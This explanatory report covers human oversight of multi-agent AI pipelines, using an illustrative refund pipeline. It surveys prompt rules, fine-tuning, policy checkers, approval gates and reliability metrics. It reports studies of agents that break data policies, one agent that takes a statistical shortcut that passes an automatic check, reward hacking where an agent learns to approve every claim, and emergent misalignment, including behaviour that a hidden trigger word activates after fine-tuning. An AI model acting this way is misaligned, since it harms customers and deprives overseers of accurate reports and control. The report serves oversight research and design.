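# Human oversight of multi-agent AI pipelines: policy design, auditing and the curation of training data

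## Agents, pipelines and human oversight: the terms

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside a software loop. It plans a task, acts through tools such as databases and payment systems, observes the result and repeats. Organisations now connect several agents into multi-agent pipelines, in which the output of one agent becomes the input of another. Human oversight means supervising a pipeline so that people can recognise and correct its failures. Builders can set an agent's behaviour through instructions in a prompt, further training on examples, or written rules that separate software enforces. Testing whether these three methods need different amounts of oversight requires clear definitions, because researchers use several of the key terms in more than one way.

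### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts on its environment with the tools available, and observes the outcome, which informs the next plan. The harness is the software that keeps this loop running. It turns the model's text into actions, such as a database query, and turns the results back into text for the model. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026) lists permissions, memory and logging among the harness's other jobs. The harness matters for oversight because a model on its own only produces text. An action reaches a bank account or a customer's inbox through the surrounding software, so that software is the natural place to record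 or delay it.

Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it has such a loop. A fixed sequence of model calls is a workflow, and a reader can find its steps in the code before it runs, whereas an agent's steps are determined only as it runs. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the sequence of steps an agent takes an execution path, in which each step has an action type, an input and an output. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can follow different paths, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. A person who checks one run and finds it sound has therefore learned something about the agent, but cannot assume that the next run will also be sound.

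### How a pipeline passes work along

One agent can affect another through a structured message, a note in plain English or a file that both can open. A handoff is the point where one agent finishes and the next takes over, and its format affects the outcome. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot forwards a free-text request that leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to complete a form instead, the empty airport field stops the booking until someone fills it in. Form fields are also easier for people to log and check than free text.

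In some pipelines, a top-level agent called an orchestrator splits up the task and assigns the parts to subagents. In others, the work passes through a sequence of stages. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare, with coding the main exception. Where companies did combine agents in customer-facing systems, they typically used discrete handoffs, often with only one agent active at a time. These findings come from selected firms at one point in time, not a survey, but they suggest that a simple sequence of stages is a reasonable example to use.

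### An example: 10,000 refund claims a month

Take an invented online retailer whose pipeline handles 10,000 refund claims a month. This number and all the others in the example are illustrative.

A prompted agent reads the customer's message and any photographs, then fills in a record with the order number, the amount and the reason for the claim. A fine-tuned agent looks up the order history and sorts the claim into a category such as damaged goods, missing parcel or suspected fraud. The lookup is included because, without a tool and a loop, the classifier would be a single model call and not an agent in the strict sense. A policy-governed agent then proposes a payment, and separate software compares the proposal with the retailer's written rules before any money moves. These rules might hold every payment above $200 for a person to decide, or block a second refund on the same order.

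If the first agent misreads $40 as $140, the payment rules will apply, quite correctly, to the wrong amount.

### Three ways of setting behaviour

A prompt-based agent takes its task behaviour mainly from instructions that the model receives when it runs. These include the system prompt (standing text that the builder writes) and often files of project rules or saved notes that the harness adds to the model's input. The model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, do not change. Anyone can read the instructions, and an editor can change them in minutes. The instructions cannot stop an action, though. An instruction never to email customer data without approval makes such an email less likely, as Kaptein and colleagues put it, but does not block it if the model produces it anyway.

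A fine-tuned agent uses a model whose weights have been trained further on examples of the task. Each example either has a label, which is the answer or judgement the model should learn to reproduce, or is a trajectory, which is a record of the steps an agent took on one task. For the refund classifier, the examples would be past claims with the categories that staff chose. The retailer's idea of "suspected fraud" is then stored in the weights, where nobody can read it as a sentence. To check it, people can read the examples and the labellers' guidance, and test the model.

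A policy-governed agent proposes actions, and a component outside its model checks them against written rules. This component may be a policy engine, which is software that allows each action, blocks it or passes it to a person, or a guard, which is a separate model that judges whether the action complies. The check can take earlier steps into account. For example, reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless on their own, but an email sent after the database read may leak customer data. An ordinary permission system typically cannot treat that email differently from any other, because it grants or withholds access to each tool once, regardless of what the agent does later.

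These labels describe where the deploying organisation has put its task rules, and real systems mix them. The refund agent that pays also has a prompt, and its model had extensive training before the retailer received it. The same rule can also be in more than one place. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had the policy in their prompt with a setup that used a trained guard. The guard setup cut the success rate of attacks by 40–44% in relative terms and rejected fewer legitimate requests than prompting alone. More than half of the original attack success rate remained, so a guard does not guarantee that the policy is enforced. The guard was itself a model fine-tuned on examples of compliant and non-compliant tool calls, so an organisation that adopts one has a second trained system to maintain.

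### Two senses of "policy"

To a compliance officer, a policy is a set of written rules on what an agent may do and when. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is the learned mapping from situations to actions, usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. *HarnessForge* (2026) uses the word in this second sense. Its experiments improve an agent's harness and policy together. Without the policy part, the first-round score on the ToolHop benchmark fell from 46.15 to 44.62.

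Written and learned policies are easy to confuse because they share a name and a written policy can also take the form of a function. Kaptein and colleagues define a compliance policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would break the rule. A learned policy instead returns the action itself. The refund classifier has a learned policy, while the payment rules are a written one. Here "policy" on its own always means the written rules, and the other kind is always called a "learned policy".

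### What oversight requires

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, divides effective oversight into four conditions. The first is adequate knowledge of what the system can do and how it tends to fail. A refunds supervisor, for example, might need to know that the first agent often misreads handwritten receipts. The second is observation, which means seeing what the agents did, including the steps between the claim and the payment. The third is control, the power to direct the system by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation and forbidding some actions. The fourth is timely intervention, which means pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting down an agent before its errors compound.

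Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders nonetheless tend to focus on intervention, and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

One of their cases shows how an error can be missed when nobody observes an agent's work. The laboratory asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The right method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent used a single fly to represent the group, and the answer passed the automatic check because that fly happened to be close to the group average. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Such a review is not always practical. Passi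 and Singh also describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) instead uses four requirements for the overseer: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise risks), self-control and fitting intentions. The first two largely overlap with the conditions above. The other two concern the overseer's own state, since a tired or indifferent person may miss a problem despite having every tool. Passi and Singh treat much of this as a matter for the employer, who must supply time, training and authority. Their list suits a pipeline better in one respect, because it makes timing a separate condition, and even a supervisor with full knowledge and authority cannot prevent a payment that has already been made.

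Neither list provides a way to judge whether oversight has worked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) does, in a working definition that came out of a cross-disciplinary seminar. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which particular people have the job of monitoring a system and intervening, and it judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an approval screen has no value as oversight until someone can show that it prevented or limited harm.

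### Before, during and after an action

At an approval gate, an action waits until a person accepts or rejects it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sensibly distinguishes steps that only read data, which may need no interruption, from steps that change something, which may need confirmation first. The agent must ask before it acts, because asking after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control", in the words of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). A gate on every refund would require 10,000 decisions a month, or about 450 each working day, so the retailer has to choose which refunds wait.

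That choice deserves as much scrutiny as the approvals themselves. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a reviewer at a gate decides whether one action is acceptable at that moment. Earlier steps may already have broken a rule, and the reviewer will not know unless the system shows those steps. In their view, approval is one more step in the agent's path, and much of the oversight depends on the rules for when to ask and what to show.

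A supervisor watches for signs of trouble while the agents run and can interrupt them, but does not approve each action. A researcher in Passi and Singh's laboratory did something close to this with a simple plot of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. In the refund pipeline, the equivalent might be a chart of hourly payouts. Writers on the subject often call a person who approves or completes parts of the work a human in the loop, and one who monitors from a distance a human on the loop. A human in command answers for the wider consequences of deploying the system.

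Review takes place after the agents have finished. Reviewers examine the agents' outputs and the trace, which is the log of what the agents received, did and passed on. Reviews range from rereading a few cases to an audit, which is a structured examination against stated criteria. A review is too late to stop a bad refund, but the retailer may be able to recover the money and can prevent another one.

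### Design time and run time

A second distinction, which applies to the system as a whole, is between design time and run time. At design time, people word the prompt, choose and label the training examples, write the rules and test the result. Run time begins when live claims arrive. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that human involvement matters at both stages and in hindsight, but that "human oversight" in its narrower sense usually refers to people who oversee a system at run time. This emphasis on run time makes sense because an agent that can take a different path on every run has no single behaviour to verify in advance.

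Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that oversight belongs to run time but divide run time into three phases: specification, action and inspection. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she has delegated nothing, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she will miss breaches of confidence. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation (passing a case to a person) before the agent starts, then inspect its work and revise them. They intend this "anticipatory oversight" to supplement intervention during the run, not replace it. Their argument is philosophical, not experimental, and they discuss the objection that such a scheme could create an illusion of control.

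On their account, a person who sets instructions for a task is already overseeing the agent, while many others would call that configuration. The disagreement affects counts of oversight hours, because a system with few approvals may have taken a lot of work beforehand. It helps to say which decision a person is making and when. The retailer's $200 limit is a design-time decision. An employee who examines a $340 claim before the money goes out is giving approval at run time. A colleague who rereads 100 paid claims at the end of the month is reviewing past actions. If she finds that fraudsters have learned to ask for $195, the limit goes back to the people who wrote it.

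## Agents steered by prompts

Suppose the retailer adds the line "Never record a refund larger than the order total" to the prompt of the first agent in the refund pipeline. Adding or removing the line is easy, but predicting whether the agent will follow it on the next 10,000 claims is much harder.

### Why an instruction only shifts the odds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. That text includes the system prompt, the customer's message and the results of earlier tool calls. An instruction against an action makes the tokens that would trigger it less likely but still possible. If the agent breaks the rule on one claim in a thousand, the retailer gets about ten bad records a month, and no one can identify them from the prompt.

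Because a prompt is plain text, a reviewer can compare two versions line by line, and the team can undo a change completely by restoring the old one. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Among the 53 deployed systems for which they had data on how the prompt was made, people wrote it by hand in 34% and drafted it with a model's help in another 45%. Only 9% used software that automatically searches for better wordings. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, so the percentages are a rough guide to practice.

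About half of the prompts were under 500 tokens, roughly a page, which a colleague can check quickly. Some were longer than 10,000 tokens. The interviews suggest that the long ones mostly belong to agents that deal with outside customers and need many guardrails. In prompts that long, two rules may well contradict each other without anyone noticing.

### When the agent cannot see the fact that matters

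A clear, consistent rule can still fail when an agent lacks the information needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The agent shares all three files in the folder: a handbook, a setup guide and a file called Team Reference Sheet. The last is a headcount plan with pay guidance that only HR and managers may see, and HR had put it there temporarily. Neither the file name nor the tool's reply showed this.

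Their benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 risky cases of this sort and 60 safe ones that involve similar actions. The risky cases fall into eight categories. In one, the agent writes to a lawyer whose engagement has expired; in another, it sends a partner company a summary that draws on a confidential report it read earlier in the session. Five models each attempted all 120 cases, with prompt instructions to be fast and proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. People then read all 600 traces and judged what each agent had done.

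Without the organisation's rules in the prompt, the agents broke policy in 286 of the 300 risky runs (95%). When Wu and Gong added a few lines of general rules, but still withheld the facts about particular files and people, violations fell to 122 of 300 (41%). The improvement was uneven across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke policy in 15 of its 60 risky runs, three other models in 18 or 19, and GPT-5.4 nano in 51.

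The rules prevented some violations even though the agents still could not see which files were restricted, and so could not tell whether a rule applied. Wu and Gong attribute the avoided violations to caution, because the agents declined or hedged when a request looked risky.

Rewording a prompt cannot help an agent distinguish cases that look identical to it. Suppose an agent receives two refund claims with the same text. One is legitimate, but the retailer has already refunded the other order by telephone, and the agent has no access to that record. Because the text is the same, the agent proposes each refund with the same probability, p. It therefore breaks the rule against double refunds with probability p and turns away the honest customer with probability 1 − p. A stricter prompt lowers p, but the two error rates always add up to 1. To separate the claims, the agent needs either the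 refund history or a tool that looks it up and an instruction to use that tool. PhantomPolicy's published counts cover violations but not needless refusals, so they do not show how much legitimate work the more cautious agents turned down.

Wu and Gong also built a checker with access to the organisation's records, including who may read each file and which contacts are still active. It applies each proposed action to a copy of the records and tests the result against seven rules. They ran it on 599 traces from agents whose prompts did not include the rules. It classified 93% of the traces correctly, missing 37 of 304 violations and raising five false alarms. A simple scanner that searched only the visible text, for dollar amounts and words such as "salary", caught 40% of the violations.

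The checker's task was easier because the benchmark supplied complete records. When Wu and Gong deleted entries at random in a separate test, the share of violations the checker caught fell from 100% to about 87% with a tenth of the entries gone, and to 52% with half gone. An organisation that moves a rule from the prompt into such a checker therefore has to keep the checker's records current. Asking the user to confirm would not have helped much with the onboarding folder, since the user did not know about the pay guidance either.

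These figures come from one imagined company's email and file sharing, and the "just get things done" prompt probably raised the violation counts. The argument about missing facts does not depend on the exact numbers.

### When adding the rules makes things worse

Putting rules in a prompt can also backfire. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) used 200 real incidents from a financial-sector organisation's security operations centre, the team that responds to suspected attacks on its computers. Each model read every incident and proposed a response from a list of five actions, for an analyst to review before anything ran. It did this twice per incident, once with the rules section of the prompt empty and once with it filled in. The two rules that mattered both required approval, one for isolating a machine from the network and the other for restoring a machine to service.

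With the rules in the prompt, the share of GPT-5.2's plans that broke at least one rule fell from 54% to 47%, a change Barbieri and colleagues consider borderline. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 36% to 87%. Both models ran at their least random setting, and three reruns gave very similar overall rates, so chance is not a good explanation.

This is the same Claude model that did best with added rules in PhantomPolicy. A team that had seen only that result would have expected the rules to help here too.

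Barbieri and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possible cause is how they scored the plans. Each plan listed only action names, and an action that needed approval counted as a violation unless the incident file contained evidence of that approval. A model that took "requires approval" to mean "put this in front of the analyst" would score badly for doing something many supervisors would want. If this happened, the checker applied the rule differently from how the model interpreted it in the prompt. That mismatch is itself a fault that a test should reveal.

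Software that deleted unapproved actions removed 466 of them across 800 plans, and no plan lost a step that the human analysts had also taken. The analysts' own plans contained no violations, but this is a weak comparison because their approvals were inferred from a mapping table, not taken from approval logs. The study covered only two active rules at one institution, so it cannot establish how often prompted rules backfire, but it does show that a team has to measure a new rule's effect on its own task.

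### Success on every try

An agent can also handle a claim correctly on Monday and get the same claim wrong on Tuesday. To measure this, researchers run each test task several times and check how often the agent succeeds on every run. This measure is usually called pass^k, where k is the number of runs. It became common through τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a family of tests from the customer-service AI company Sierra in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database.

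If an agent succeeds c times in n runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. *Bank-World* (2026) uses this formula with eight runs per task. If the refund agent gets one claim right in six of eight runs, its ordinary success rate is 75%. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, 15 contain two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass^8 is zero.

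A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same claim, pass@8 is 100%. This measure suits a programmer who can make several attempts and keep the best, but it is of little use to the retailer, whose agent handles each claim only once.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added τ-Banking to the family, a domain in which agents have to find the relevant procedures among roughly 700 documents and then act on them. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model solved 25.5% of tasks on one try and 9.3% on all four tries, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026). GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has since put Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, without a figure for success on every run. Even when Sierra gave agents the right documents at launch, they solved only about 40% of tasks,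 so agents need the facts to apply a rule, but having them is not enough.

Other researchers have used the same measure for other office work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) on financial auditing, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) on business workflows.

| Test | Model | Runs per task | Average success | Success on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
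| τ-Banking (Sierra) | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 83.3% | 73.5% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 46.9% |

The tests differ too much for comparisons between rows to mean much, but the gap between the last two columns is useful. If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 83.3% chance of passing each run of every task in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, it would pass all three runs on only 58% of tasks. The actual figure is 73.5%, so its failures cluster in particular tasks. This helps a supervisor, because repeated testing can find the unreliable kinds of claim and the retailer can send those to a person.

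*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined what changes between runs, using 1,140 traces from six models. Agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (an average consistency score of 0.87), but the values they entered were less consistent (0.69). Some of that variation is harmless, such as a search query worded differently, but in a refund record the amount could change. A reviewer who checks only that the agent called the right tools will not see the difference.

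Waiting for a better model is also a weak plan. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The tests also need checking. Princeton HAL warns in *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys, and that an agent can act correctly and still fail those tasks every time. Sierra has since corrected many of the original tasks.

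### Who may change the prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI had a review process for such changes, but the company acknowledged that someone had bypassed it, Cheddar reported. In February 2025, an xAI co-founder had blamed a rogue employee for an earlier unapproved change that briefly made Grok suppress sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

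Prompts are attractive because they are easy to edit, but this also lets one person change an agent's behaviour for every user at once. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The added checks address the actual failure most directly, since a review that staff can skip works only if they choose to follow it. For the retailer, this means a named owner for each prompt, a second person who approves every change, and a harness that loads only the approved version. The harness should also log which prompt version handled each claim. Barbieri and colleagues recorded prompt versions in their experiment by storing each prompt with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.

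Reviewers cannot determine how an agent will behave just by reading a change to its prompt. In July 2025 Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Deleting the line was simple, but it did not undo what Grok had already posted. A team can find such effects earlier with a regression test, in which it reruns a fixed set of cases after each prompt change and compares the results with the previous version's.

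Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 75% had no such set and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Some teams also found that a new model broke prompts they had tuned to the old one, and at least one kept old models running alongside new ones for that reason. A prompt therefore needs the same test after a change of model as after a change of wording.

Test scores also vary between identical runs. In three rounds of *CRM-Agent-Bench* with the same setup, GPT-5.5 solved 451, 462 and 465 of 555 tasks, a spread of 2.5 percentage points. A team that saw a two-point drop after editing its prompt could easily blame the edit for a drop caused by noise. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) proposes measuring this variation before interpreting a difference in scores, both by rerunning the same setup and by rewording the prompt. The retailer could run each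 test claim several times under both versions, and count rule violations separately from honest claims that the agent rejected.

No test set of practical size can prove that a rare failure is absent. If 300 varied test claims produce no violations, we can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 1%, which could still mean about 100 violations a month on 10,000 claims. This is the main reason to put a check outside the model wherever a mistake costs money or is hard to undo. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and some teams let their agents read live systems but not change them.

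In the refund pipeline, ordinary software can compare the recorded amount with the order total before the record moves to the next step. This check would stop a $140 refund on a $40 order, whatever led the agent to write it. It would miss a $40 claim recorded as $30, so somebody still has to compare a sample of records with the customers' original messages.

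## Agents changed by fine-tuning

If the refund classifier starts to label honest claims as "suspected fraud", editing its prompt may not fix the problem. The retailer may have to retrain the model or return to an earlier version. People can still control such an agent, but they do most of that work before each release.

### How training changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning starts with inputs paired with desired answers. For the refund classifier, the input x is a claim with its order history, and the answer y is the category that staff chose. The training software looks up the probability that the model gives to each token of the right answer and computes a loss, a number that falls as those probabilities rise:

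L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, yₜ is the token at position t in the answer, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before it. For a single-token answer, the loss is 1.61 if the model gives that token a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if it gives it 0.9. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this with the next batch of examples. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models on 5,400 coding examples in batches of 128, which took only 43 updates.

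Most builders avoid changing every weight, because that needs a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds a correction: W′ = W + (α/r)BA. The rank r is the shorter dimension of B and A, and α scales the correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it has about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The adapter is a separate file, and removing it restores the original model. A small adapter can still change behaviour a great deal, and researchers have produced some of the side effects described below with rank-1 adapters.

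In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying example answers. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Reviewers therefore have to check the tasks, the scoring rule and a sample of attempts. If the retailer rewarded its agent for closing claims quickly, the agent could learn to approve every claim. Most of the evidence below concerns supervised fine-tuning, so it may not apply to reinforcement learning.

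The loss measures performance only on the training examples. The same weights that sort refund claims also determine how the model responds to a request for another customer's address, so an update that improves the sorting can change that response without affecting the loss. The adapter file contains only numbers, so reading it will not reveal the change. Tools for inspecting a model's internals can offer clues but do not turn those numbers into a list of rules.

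### Side effects of harmless training data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) warned early that even ordinary instruction data could weaken a model's safety training. For agents, the most direct evidence comes from Hahm, Min and colleagues' *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025). They tested five models on harmless and harmful tasks before and after training them on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding. The table shows web results for the first three models and coding results for the other two.

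| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Training seems to have affected the two models differently, although Hahm and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between capability and safety. Llama refused far less often after training, while Qwen refused more often but still carried out four times as many harmful tasks as before, presumably because it had previously attempted many of them and failed. A test that counts only refusals would have rated the new Qwen agent as safer.

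The second effect is probably not unique to fine-tuning. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that reuse saved procedures for calling tools and recovering from errors. Revisions to these procedures, chosen for success on harmless tasks, also led the agents to carry out harmful requests more often.

Models that only answer questions can also lose refusals after fine-tuning. In *SafeTune* (2026), training a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors barely changed its medical exam score, which went from 52.5% to 50.6%, but cut its refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 57.5%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found serious damage to safety after training on just 100 harmless examples. Avoiding the examples that conflicted most with safety reduced the damage but did not prevent it. *DataShield* (2026) partly explains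 the loss of refusals. It found that after training, the model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but had become more inclined to comply.

Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, so an organisation cannot assume either result for its own model. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found that versions of two Qwen3 models trained for medicine scored lower on safety than the originals, with the larger drop in the larger model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was safer than its original, while three others were less safe than theirs.

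### Emergent misalignment

Flawed training data can also change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the flaw. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting expired medicines to a bored user. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

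Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They infer that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as the content. In another experiment, the bad behaviour appeared only when the user's message contained a particular word, so a test without that word would have missed it.

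Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the eight questions behind the headline rate were chosen because they gave interesting results, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For each of eight kinds of bad behaviour, they measured the change as Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate before training and r′ the rate after, so a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, although Ministral's loss of general ability may explain part of its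 score. Qwen's result may reflect the adapters used in training more than the model itself, since they reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, while Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. The models they sampled may explain the difference, because the largest model in the first study had 70 billion parameters and the consistent cases in the second all had more than 200 billion.

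Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early helps. Betley and colleagues doubted it because skill and misalignment did not emerge at clearly separate times in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they tracked. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every few updates and looked for the last one with no significant sign of misalignment. In five of seven affected runs, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. They had no access to saved copies of GPT-4o, but cutting the size of each update to 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of task performance.

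Early stopping looks worth trying, but finding no significant sign of misalignment doesn't show that there is none, and early stopping failed in a harder case. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and no copy saved during training avoided this while keeping 90% of task performance. The training task was close to the harm they measured, so the two were hard to separate.

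Few retailers would deliberately train on bad answers, and a few mistakes are unlikely to do this much damage. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. A more plausible risk is training on past decisions from a team that routinely rejected valid claims to meet a target.

### Approving the training set

Someone should approve the training set before anyone trains on it, because it is the closest thing a fine-tuned agent has to a readable specification. The approver needs to know what the examples contain, whether their labels are sound, and where they came from. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) found with Llama 3.3 70B that reading the examples cannot show where they came from.

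Dixit used another model to generate about 1,000 records of agents at work, some with harmful steps such as slowing down another program's process. After training on them, Llama leaked confidential information in 24.9% of test runs, up from 4.6%. Deleting the harmful steps before training lowered the rate only to 24.6%. The rate was 15.5% after training on records that the generating model wrote as harmless from the start, and 7.3% after training on a public set of tool-use examples. The harmful intent apparently left traces in the remaining steps, even though they used standard tool names and looked normal.

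Each leak rate comes from a single test prompt and one base model, so the size of the rates may not generalise. Their ordering still gives a reviewer good reason to ask which model wrote the synthetic examples and what instructions it had, and to reject a cleaned-up set that began as a harmful one. Toxicity filters are not enough, because harmless-looking examples that weaken safety can pass through them (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026).

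### Testing and signing off each version

The retailer needs to test the trained model even after approving the training data. It needs one test set of claims that the model did not see in training, and another for behaviour that the training did not target. The second set might include a message in which a customer asks the agent to look up a neighbour's address. Testers should also run both sets on the original model, so they can tell whether a 5% failure rate, for example, has risen from 1%.

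Each untrained behaviour needs its own score. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the usual eight questions, and in 68% of pairs at least one specific behaviour differed by more than 0.20 on their scale. The largest gaps were most often in deception. The tests should also use the agent's real output format, because Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when questions resembled the training data in form.

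*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to safety tests with incoherent text, which automated judges score unreliably. The verdict on a model could also change with the choice of test or judge. A person should therefore read a sample of the answers, including some that passed.

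Training the same model twice on the same data can produce different behaviour, as shown by the cases that appeared in only one run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) calls for several training runs and repeated tests to estimate safety robustly. A release decision requires, at minimum, testing the exact version that will go live. A pass for last month's version does not cover this month's, even if the retailer added only a few hundred claims.

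Suppose a new version sorts 96% of test claims correctly, up from 94%, but complies with nine of 200 improper lookup requests, up from one. It would sort about 200 more claims correctly each month. Whoever signs off the release has to decide whether to accept the extra risk for that gain or hold the version back until the harness limits lookups to the order in the claim. It is better to agree what increase in improper lookups would block a release before anyone sees the accuracy gain and wants to keep it. The sign-off record should identify the base model, adapter, training set, training settings and prompt, since changing any of them creates a different agent.

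### Rollback, repair and new base models

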